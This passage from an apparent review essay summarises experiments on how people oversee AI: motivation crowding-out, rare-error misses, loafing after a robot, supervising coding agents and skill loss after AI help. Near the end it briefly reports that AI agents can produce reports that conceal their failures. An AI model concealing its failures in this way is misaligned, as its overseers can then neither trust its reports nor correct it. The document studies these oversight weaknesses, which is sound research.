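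An overall gain can also hide harm to some patients. In the illustration, the AI misses cancer in ten of every 100 women who have it. Radiologists would find about seven of those ten cancers without the AI, but only about four with it. About three women are therefore worse off with the AI, although many others are better off.

Whether the balance is favourable depends on the AI's error rate, which is hard for a clinician to judge when seeing one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly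 test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

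## Ownership, meaning and motivation in shared work

The clinicians who followed wrong advice seem to have wanted the right diagnosis, but people can also stop caring about a task. A radiologist who used to write every report herself may come to feel that the reports belong to the tool and that checking them is a chore. Her own reasons to do the job well would then be weaker, an effect called motivation crowding-out.

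The difference from effort substitution lies in what the overseer expects to gain from checking a case. With p again as the AI's error rate and q(e) as the chance that effort e catches an error, this expected gain is

p · q(e) · (w + m),

where w is what the overseer gains from others for catching an error, for instance through pay, and m is how much catching it matters to her personally. When a more accurate AI lowers p, she checks less, but she would check more again if the AI got worse. Crowding-out lowers m, so she may check less even though the AI makes as many errors as before and careful work still pays.

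A small bonus can therefore backfire. Suppose w is 2, m is 8, and any bonus cuts m to 5 by making the work feel like a transaction. A bonus of 1 lowers the total from 10 to 8, while a bonus of 6 raises it to 13.

### Small payments, fines and control

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that participants did worse when offered a very small payment for results than when offered none. They gave 160 students in Israel a 50-question test. Students who received only a flat fee answered 28.4 questions correctly on average. Those who also earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23.1, while those who earned one or three shekels averaged 34.7 and 34.1 respectively. In a second experiment, school pupils collected donations for charity. Unpaid pupils collected about 239 shekels on average, those promised the equivalent of 1% of their collections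 raised 154, and those promised 10% raised 219.

The same researchers studied penalties in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six of ten Israeli day-care centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have felt they were now paying for the extra time instead of imposing on the staff.

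Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of control instead of money in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and a second player received two points for each. Before that choice, the second player could impose a minimum. When the possible minimum was 10 points, first players gave an average of 23.0 points if left free and 17.5 if the minimum was imposed. Imposing a minimum of 20 points made little difference, because it secured most of what people would have given anyway.

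These effects vary a good deal. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the control experiment four times and again found hidden costs, but usually not large enough to make control counterproductive. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) cites an experiment by David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval in which monitoring reduced effort only above a certain level. It also cites a field experiment in call centres where workers seemed to cheat when it was worth the risk. An employer who stops monitoring to protect people's motivation may lose more effort than this preserves.

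### When an AI did the creative part

None of those experiments involved an AI. To test whether an AI's involvement weakens motivation, an experimenter has to keep the contributed work the same, because a better draft leaves less to do. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) did this in *When AI Does the Work* by changing only a label. Their preregistered experiment was part of nationally representative surveys of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. All participants rated the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half read that AI-powered marketing software had.

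Participants reported how meaningful they found the task, on a scale from 1 to 7, before they saw the slogans and again after rating them. The study also recorded whether they did optional extra work at the end by suggesting a slogan of their own.

| Effect of the AI label | United States | Netherlands | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in meaning (points on the 7-point scale) | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
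| Share who wrote a slogan (percentage points) | −0.5 | −4.4 | −3.4 |

The combined fall in meaning is very small, at 0.066 standard deviations, and isn't statistically significant in either country alone. Even Dutch participants who thought a professional had written the slogans lowered their rating of the task by 0.47 points after doing it, almost seven times the effect of the AI label.

The fall in voluntary effort is more substantial. About 26% of all participants wrote a slogan, so a fall of 3.4 points is a relative drop of 13%. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary by the same researchers, describes the effects as similar in the two countries. However, the effort estimate comes almost entirely from the Dutch sample, though the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

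Ordinary effort substitution can't explain the drop, because the professional had supposedly done the same amount of the work as the software. Participants may have reasoned that software can produce another hundred slogans for free, which would make their own less useful. But they trusted the software less than the professional to write a good slogan, and rated its slogans as slightly less creative and persuasive, which should have made their own ideas more useful. Lost motivation therefore seems the better explanation. It is less clear that participants lost motivation because the task felt less meaningful, since the Americans reported the larger fall in meaning but wrote almost as many slogans as before.

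The measure also has little to do with checking. Someone who no longer wants to contribute an idea may still read an AI's work critically. These participants judged the AI's work more harshly than the same work by a person.

#### What people say and what they do

Other studies also find that an AI label affects opinions more reliably than behaviour. Nikolova and colleagues describe three earlier experiments, with about 700 participants in total, in which people imagined creative jobs and found them less meaningful if an AI was involved. These effects appear larger than those in the slogan experiment, but the jobs were hypothetical.

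In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson had 654 people read a short story attributed to either a human author or an AI. Readers thought less of the story when it was attributed to an AI, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much for the ending. Some who had chosen to work for the ending then typed out text to earn it, and those who had seen the AI label typed about 19% more words. This difference may not apply to readers in general, since it was measured only among people who had chosen to work. Still, an overseer who complains about an AI is not necessarily putting in less effort.

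How much of the work people do themselves may affect their sense of ownership. According to an abstract reposted in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, Lee, Yin and colleagues ran an experiment with 269 people and a survey of 270. They concluded that relying on an AI reduced people's self-reported sense of ownership, confidence in working without it and sense of meaning in the work. They also concluded that active collaboration weakened these effects. Brookings recommends that employers make individual contributions visible and give workers real responsibility for the final output, which is sensible advice, though the slogan experiment did not test it.

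### Editing an abstract by a person or an AI

Researchers who revise an AI's draft are closer to overseers, because somebody else will judge the result. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) recruited 297 people with a background in computer science and gave each three abstracts to improve. Some participants received the published abstracts of recent papers, and others received abstracts that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. The researchers told half of each group who or what had written the text.

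Authors earned $15 for taking part and another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random. The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published one without knowing which kind of draft the author had started from. Hazra and colleagues measured editing by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the final version.

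| Draft by | Author knew the source | Average edit (characters) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Person | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Authors who did not know the source changed 65 fewer characters in the AI's drafts than in the human ones. This is probably not because the work felt less meaningful or less their own, since nobody had told them that an AI was involved. They rated the AI's drafts as more readable (73 versus 68 out of 100), and authors generally changed readable drafts less, so this looks like effort substitution.

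The effect of knowing the source is a better test of motivation. If AI authorship discouraged people, telling them that an AI had written the draft should have reduced their editing more than telling them that a person had. The estimated reduction was larger for drafts they knew a person had written. Authors changed 35 fewer characters when they knew that an AI had written the draft, which could be chance (p = 0.18), and 62 fewer when they knew that a person had (p = 0.045). Even the second result is weaker than its p-value suggests, because the test treats each author's three abstracts as if three different people had edited them.

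Editing also varied with expertise, which the average doesn't show. Authors with doctorates edited the AI's drafts more than the human ones, while less qualified authors edited them less. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the quirks of AI text and that beginners mistake its fluency for quality. If so, the beginners' lighter editing reflects a lack of skill more than a lack of effort. Four in five authors were students, though, so probably few had doctorates.

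Authors who said they would use AI for such work also edited less when they knew the draft came from an AI, which could mean they trusted the tool.

Reviewers accepted similar shares of abstracts in all four groups. The largest gap was nearly seven percentage points, in favour of authors who knew that they were editing AI text over those who did not, and it was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Hazra and colleagues suggest that editing behaviour explains part of this gap, because heavily edited abstracts did better with reviewers. But authors who knew about the AI edited less on average, so the amount of editing can't explain their higher acceptance rate. They may have chosen their changes better.

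The study's main weakness as evidence about oversight is that the drafts contained no planted errors. An author who checks every sentence against the paper, finds nothing wrong and changes nothing has the same edit distance as one who accepts the draft without reading it. Reviewers also did not judge any unedited AI drafts, so there is no way to tell how much the editing improved them.

### Teachers who left harsh marks standing

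In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) planted marking errors that took almost no effort to check. In a preregistered experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers each saw one student exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The mark was randomly labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grader. Teachers then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

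| Mark of 5 was | Distance from fair mark, colleague's label | Distance from fair mark, AI's label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away from the fair mark. Teachers corrected a little over half of the error in a harsh mark when it was labelled as a colleague's, and a little under half when it was labelled as an AI's. The raw difference is 0.20 points. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subject and region, it is 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), and the 22% that Goulas and colleagues report comes from this adjusted figure. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference.

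Neither reduced effort nor lost motivation easily explains this. Finding the fair mark took a few seconds under either label, and a teacher who could not be bothered to correct an AI, or who no longer cared about its grading, would have left its lenient marks uncorrected too. The interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but Goulas and colleagues tested the difference between the two effects directly and found it significant.

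The researchers' explanation is that a strict AI looks competent. In their analysis, the teachers' views of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect on harsh marks. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after deciding on a mark, so some may have chosen a rating to fit their decision. The experiment shows that the label changed what teachers did, but it doesn't establish why.

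The teachers' general opinion of AI was a poor guide to their behaviour. On a scale from −5 to 5, they rated their willingness to let an AI grade at −1.0 on average, yet they corrected a harsh mark less when it was labelled as an AI's than as a colleague's. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology, although the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. By contrast, the physicians in Gaube and colleagues' earlier experiment followed wrong advice about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

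The design is a limited model of oversight. Each teacher marked a single exercise and earned nothing for getting it right, since the only reward was a half-euro donation to charity. Real grading, unlike this exercise, rarely comes with a list of which answers are correct. Effort could matter much more when the evidence takes work to find.

### When an AI grades the overseer

An organisation that doubts its overseers may want to audit them, and an AI can do this cheaply. Almog and colleagues had both people and ChatGPT grade about 4,000 image captions. Three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each, at a total cost of $6,480. ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day of a researcher's time. But if AI auditing makes overseers work less, it may end up costing more than it saves.

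Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, looked for such an effect among 1,491 American volunteers who wrote fundraising messages for a food bank. Some expected people to grade their message, and others expected an AI. Some volunteers in each group could earn one cent for each point of their grade, out of 100, and $10 if their message ranked among the best 20. Without telling the volunteers, the researchers recorded how long each of them spent writing.

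Volunteers without performance pay who expected human graders wrote for 294 seconds on average. Performance pay added 42 seconds among those expecting human graders, so there was no sign of the crowding-out that Gneezy and Rustichini found with small payments. Among volunteers with performance pay, those who expected an AI grader wrote for 23 seconds less than those who expected people, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.09). Without performance pay, the difference was 7 seconds and could easily be due to chance.

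The pattern was clearer when Abel and colleagues split the volunteers, as planned in advance, by how much they cared about food shortages. Among the less committed half, AI grading reduced writing time by 36 seconds without pay and 40 seconds with it, or 12% to 14%. The more committed half wrote for about as long regardless of who graded them. Pay generally raised effort but did not lessen the negative effect of AI grading.

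Part of the loss is a reasonable response to a grader that seems unreliable, since there is less point in writing a good message if it is no more likely than a mediocre one to get a good grade. Volunteers thought the AI was worse at recognising effective messages, but controlling for this belief removed only about a quarter of the fall in writing time. Writing time also fell among the less committed volunteers when no money depended on the grade, so a smaller expected bonus can't be the whole explanation. This is the most direct evidence here that an AI's involvement can reduce motivation itself.

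The researchers told one group, truthfully, that the AI would look for sympathetic, relatable and moving messages, as a person might. These volunteers believed that it would use those criteria, but they didn't think it would grade any better, and they didn't work harder. A week later, the volunteers learned whether their message had ranked above or below the median, and could write another slogan without pay. Among those who had never been paid, people ranked below the median by an AI spent about 13 seconds less on the new slogan than people ranked below the median by human graders, but this difference was only borderline significant.

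#### Handing the work to another AI

The caption writers in a study by Almog and colleagues responded differently. The 208 participants each described 20 images, knowing whether a person or ChatGPT would judge their captions, and earned $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image. Those judged by ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters compared with 229) in less time (85 seconds compared with 94). They also pasted in text for 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for those judged by a person.

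Pasting was the researchers' main sign that people were using outside help, including other AI tools. It also accounts for the time saved, since people took about equally long whoever was judging, both among captions with pasted text and among those without it.

It is less certain that the captions got worse. ChatGPT gave lower grades to captions whose writers expected it to judge them (6.05 out of 9) than to captions written for a human judge (6.32). The graduate students gave slightly higher grades to the captions written for ChatGPT (5.07 compared with 4.97). ChatGPT and the students both favored the captions written for a human judge only when Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, but that comparison discounts the extra detail in a longer caption, which may have been a real improvement.

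The shift toward outside tools would be the more serious problem for oversight. Suppose a company pays people to review an AI's answers and uses a second AI to grade their written reviews. If the reviewers responded as the caption writers did, they would produce longer reviews and let a chatbot write more of them. The company would be paying for a human check that consists mostly of one AI grading another. Bainbridge's doubt about operators' logs applies here too. An audit that tests whether reviewers found a known error would be harder to pass with chatbot-written reviews than one that grades how thorough the reviews look.

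Volunteers and caption writers may also be poor stand-ins for experts. A radiologist probably resembles the committed half of the food bank's volunteers, while someone who labels training data for a few cents an item may be closer to the less committed half. If that is right, AI auditing would do the most harm among the labelers whose judgments shape later models.

Almog and colleagues point to tennis umpires, whose calls a machine has audited in public. In an earlier study, *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (2024), Almog and other co-authors found that umpires made fewer mistakes overall after a ball-tracking system began to review their calls. The umpires also became more inclined to call a ball in, so they made fewer wrong "out" calls and more wrong "in" calls. No person had reviewed the calls in this way before, so the study can't show whether human reviewers would have had the same effect.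 But the umpires plainly kept trying, and they seem to have worked hardest to avoid the mistakes that were most embarrassing to have overturned. A radiologist whose auditor looks only for missed bleeds might likewise miss fewer of them, partly by raising more false alarms.

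## Watching for errors that rarely come

In experiments on wrong AI advice, clinicians usually see errors far more often than they would at work, where an overseer may read hundreds of correct outputs between errors. Her attention may drift, or she may start to need more evidence before she believes something is wrong. If a machine or a colleague has already checked the output, she may also rely on that check and look less carefully herself.

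### Attention over a long session

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from research on vigilance. In the classic experiments, people watch for a brief signal that they can miss if they look away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical screening is different because the image stays on screen until the expert moves on. A momentary lapse therefore matters less. The limit probably applies better to someone watching an AI agent's actions scroll past than to a radiologist who reads at her own pace.

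People who inspect images at their own pace speed up, but they don't necessarily get worse. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects for about 90 minutes. They spent about 19 seconds on each picture at first and about 11 seconds in the second half. Those who worked alone found 80% of the defects over the whole session and 85% of five test defects near the end, so they had probably just become quicker with practice.

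*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) found a slight decline in detection during the session in one of two experiments where people searched noisy images for a letter. People working alone found an average of 3.2 of the nine targets in the last quarter of the session, compared with 3.5 per quarter overall. Neither experiment lasted as long as a working day.

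### Missing what rarely appears

People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a similar experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

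Experts seem to have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 test mammograms in a single session, knowing they were in a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the full group had missed 30% in the clinic. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers, so lack of skill can't explain those misses.

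The clinic also differed from the laboratory in other ways, and interruptions or time pressure may have contributed. Evans and colleagues argue that weak motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists should have cared more about patients they thought were real.

The effect may be stronger for very rare kinds of target. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security. Players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An AI that is wrong on 1% of its outputs may make a particular kind of mistake, such as inventing a reference, much less often. A reviewer who is good at catching its usual mistakes could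 still miss a rare one.

All of this evidence comes from studies of people searching images. Someone who reviews an AI's legal memo or computer code is also looking for rare faults, but she can follow up a suspicion by opening a source or running a test, so the effect could be quite different in size for her.

### Why people can miss more while trying hard

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, and their criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not change reliably, and professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the smallest studies tended to report the largest shifts.

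Such a shift is often reasonable. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd that is nine times as common in wrong outputs as in correct ones. If half of all outputs are wrong, this one has a 90% chance of being wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 8%, and she should let the output through unless a missed error is at least 11 times as harmful as a false alarm. A missed cancer may well be that much more harmful, but reviewers can still develop a habit of dismissing weak evidence of one.

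A reviewer can therefore work hard and still miss more errors when errors are rare. She may examine every part of an image, notice a faint mark, and dismiss it, even though she would have reported it in a batch full of cancers. Looking longer doesn't help in such cases because she has already seen the mark.

Effort still matters, because people also have a threshold for giving up. The leading model that Caruso and colleagues describe has two thresholds, and the rarity of targets could affect both. One determines how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and the other determines how long she searches before concluding that there isn't one.

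The mammogram results suggest that more than the first threshold changed. Radiologists went from missing 12% of cancers to missing 30% in the clinic. If this happened only because they wanted more evidence, then under the standard signal-detection model their false alarm rate should have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but it was 20%. They may have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, although with only 50 healthy cases the difference could be partly due to chance.

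Another possibility is that people stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This explanation is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion for reporting a target, because someone who answers "nothing there" without really looking will also miss targets and raise few false alarms.

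Attempts to reduce the effect have had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including slower responses and working in pairs, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. In later work, intrinsic motivation reduced the effect, according to the title of the 2025 paper on false feedback, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards can improve the detection of rare targets. But when rarity and reward had opposing effects, rarity had the stronger influence. Planted errors may also help, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports a smaller effect when known targets are inserted.

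The rarity of errors may have less effect on people who seldom learn whether they were right. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was much larger when people received feedback after every trial, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there had been nothing to find. Many overseers get no such feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate how much rarity affects them. But a programmer whose AI-written code passes one automatic test after another does get similar feedback, because each pass suggests that there was no error to find.

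### When errors become ten times rarer

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. She misses 20% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct outputs. A better AI then makes only five errors per 1,000. The table shows the results if her criterion stays the same, and if she instead requires stronger evidence before rejecting an output and misses 40% of errors. The miss rates come from the luggage experiment, and her sensitivity is the same throughout.

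| | 50 errors | 5 errors, same criterion | 5 errors, stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 95 | about 100 | about 31 |

The AI now makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that get through has fallen only fivefold. The better AI still leaves fewer errors than the worse one, and would do so even if she missed all five of the errors it made. A smaller improvement in the AI could make no difference, though. If the new AI made 25 errors and she missed 40% of them, ten would still get through.

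With the better AI, overseers who use the stricter criterion miss one more error per 1,000 outputs but raise about 69 fewer false alarms. That is worthwhile if a false alarm means redoing an hour's work and a missed error wastes a few hours, but not if the error could kill somebody.

### Checking after a robot

An overseer may also do less because a person or machine has already checked the work. *Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment tested whether it also happens when the other worker is a robot.

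The analysis included 42 students, who each inspected the same 320 pictures. Half of them worked alone. The others believed they were double-checking an industrial robot arm, which they had watched appear to inspect some boards. The robot's marks identified every defect in the first three quarters of the pictures but missed five in the last quarter. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and how long they took.

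Students who inspected boards after the robot uncovered about as much of each board, and spent about as long on it, as students who worked alone. They also said they had tried just as hard and felt just as responsible. But they found an average of 3.3 of the five defects that the robot had missed, while students who worked alone found 4.2. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw. If so, time and area searched would be poor measures of effort, and so would the seconds and clicks recorded in most studies of AI oversight.

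The result is less certain than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Students also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, so those who chose to work with a robot may have differed from the others from the start. The researchers left the last quarter out of their tests of time and area, although the robot missed the defects in that quarter. Their graphs show similar search times there, but the tests don't rule out a difference.

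The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result, without any loafing. Students who worked alone came across defects in about a quarter of the pictures. Those who followed the robot had no unmarked defects to find in the first 240 pictures and five in the last 80, which may have made them stricter about what counted as a defect. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having people work alone on pictures with the same few unmarked defects and the rest already marked, without mentioning a robot or a partner.

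Studies of human pairs also give mixed evidence of loafing. In Cymek's first experiment, the second inspector did not see the first one's marks. Neither inspector put in less effort than people working alone, and together they found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable partner. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant, and it may have arisen because first inspectors worked harder when they knew someone would see their marks. When the marks stopped in the last quarter, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone.

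Loafing was clearer in an earlier study that Cymek describes, in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who could see a reliable partner's ratings checked much less and missed more defects. In Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation, too, how well people monitored depended on whether they had other tasks. A second checker may therefore be most likely to check less carefully when she has other work, as overseers usually do.

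### Supervising a coding agent

People who supervise AI agents usually have other things to do, and the agent often supplies its own evidence that the work is fine. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. They said they checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short and when the AI had been doing well. One watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. Some said they had chosen to check less, while others had noticed only when something went wrong. These are self-reports, so they don't show how well anyone matched their checking to the actual risk.

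The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic check and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it contained a defect but passed the check. Participants had been told that the check covered only basic functions.

In one of these tasks, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

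Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. The published counts show what went wrong with the other 43:

| What the participant did | Silent defects left in |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, for instance by asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
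| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Complete neglect was rare. Most people did something extra, but usually something that could not have revealed the defect. Low effort probably explains some of this, since asking an agent to check its own work is easier than thinking of a good test. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve more effort. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though fixing a defect itself takes time.

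More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience in delegating work to AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants usually didn't realise that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. About the same proportion of people did extra checks as before, but more of those checks revealed the defect, and people interpreted them better. One participant had concluded that the questions might contain traps. Practice may also have helped.

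A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Even if the pattern is real, four of the six tasks contained some kind of defect, so participants had far more reminders than they would get from an agent that fails once a week.

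### Approving less and interrupting more

Many agents ask for permission before they act, which can lead to the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Their paper also cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

A user who approves nearly everything may still be reviewing carefully. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one of them is harmful. A perfect overseer approves 199 of them (99.5%), and someone who never reads them approves all 200, so the approval rate alone is almost no help in judging whether anyone is paying attention.

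Users may therefore do better to approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt only when something seems wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly write that good oversight doesn't require constant vigilance, and that checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. At five seconds each, 200 requests take about 17 minutes. If the agent asked only about the 20 actions that would be hardest to undo, the user could spend 50 seconds on each in the same time. If the harmful action was among them, it should also be easier to catch, because it would be one in 20 instead of one in 200.

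This depends on choosing the right 20 actions. If the harmful action is among the other 180, the user will catch it only if she happens to be watching and recognises the harm. Even then she may be too late, since interrupting an agent doesn't restore a deleted file or reverse a payment already sent.

Selective interruption works best when trouble is visible. Participants in the coding experiment readily noticed failures that the automatic check flagged, but missed most of the defects it didn't flag. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can also produce reports that conceal their failures. A user who waits for a sign of trouble before stepping in is then relying on the agent to provide it.

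## Whether effort and skill return when the AI is removed

When an AI agent conceals its failures, or a hospital's AI tool breaks down, an overseer must rely on her own judgement. If she had only been letting the AI's effort replace her own, she should work harder again once the help stops, because her own checking now matters more. But she may have lost the habit of trying, or the skill, and a newcomer may never have developed that skill.

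### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each solution, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and participants worked on three more problems alone. A control group worked on all 15 without AI. Anyone could skip a problem. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

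| Unaided test | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, control group | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm from using AI, because its screening removed 25% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment screened people before they had any help. The gap in accuracy shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in how often the groups skipped problems was no longer significant (p = 0.24).

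A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so extra skipping can account for at most a little over half of each gap in accuracy. The rest comes from wrong answers to attempted problems. The AI group may have tried less hard on these, but it had also practised less. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems without help, and people get better at fractions with practice, so some of the gap may reflect missed improvement rather than lost ability.

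How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group. However, people chose how to use the AI, and those who said they had ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. Ignoring the AI shouldn't have improved their fraction skills, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, although a pretest of three easy problems found no significant differences. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

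Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. Participants may also have been annoyed to lose a useful tool. They had little reason to persist, since they earned a fixed fee and knew they wouldn't be penalized for wrong answers. The test began as soon as the AI was removed and had only three problems, so we can't tell whether effort would have recovered by the next day.

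The experiments show that brief help can reduce unaided effort in people with little at stake, but none of the participants were experts. The results are weak evidence about someone like a radiologist, who has built her skill over decades and has a patient who depends on the result.

### Uneven effects on learning

In a study of logic puzzles, how well people later worked alone varied with how much the AI had revealed and how often they had asked for its help. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, analysed results from 132 people with university degrees who had to put six objects in the right order. Participants worked alone for eight minutes, then with or without AI for 20 minutes, then alone for another eight. The AI correctly revealed the position of either one object or three, depending on the group. Participants could use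 it at most once per puzzle, and doing so lowered the score for a solved puzzle by a fifth of a point.

People with the three-object AI did better while they had it, and afterwards did about as well as people who had never had AI. The one-object AI didn't improve people's performance while they had it, and they did somewhat worse afterwards, though this result was borderline (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suspect that such a small hint interrupted people's reasoning without saving them much work.

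People varied widely around these averages. Participants who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for people who had started at a similar level and never asked. They also took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78. Lighter users did about as well as similar people who never asked. However, there were only 24 heavy users, and they were matched on only eight minutes of earlier work, so they might have learned more slowly anyway.

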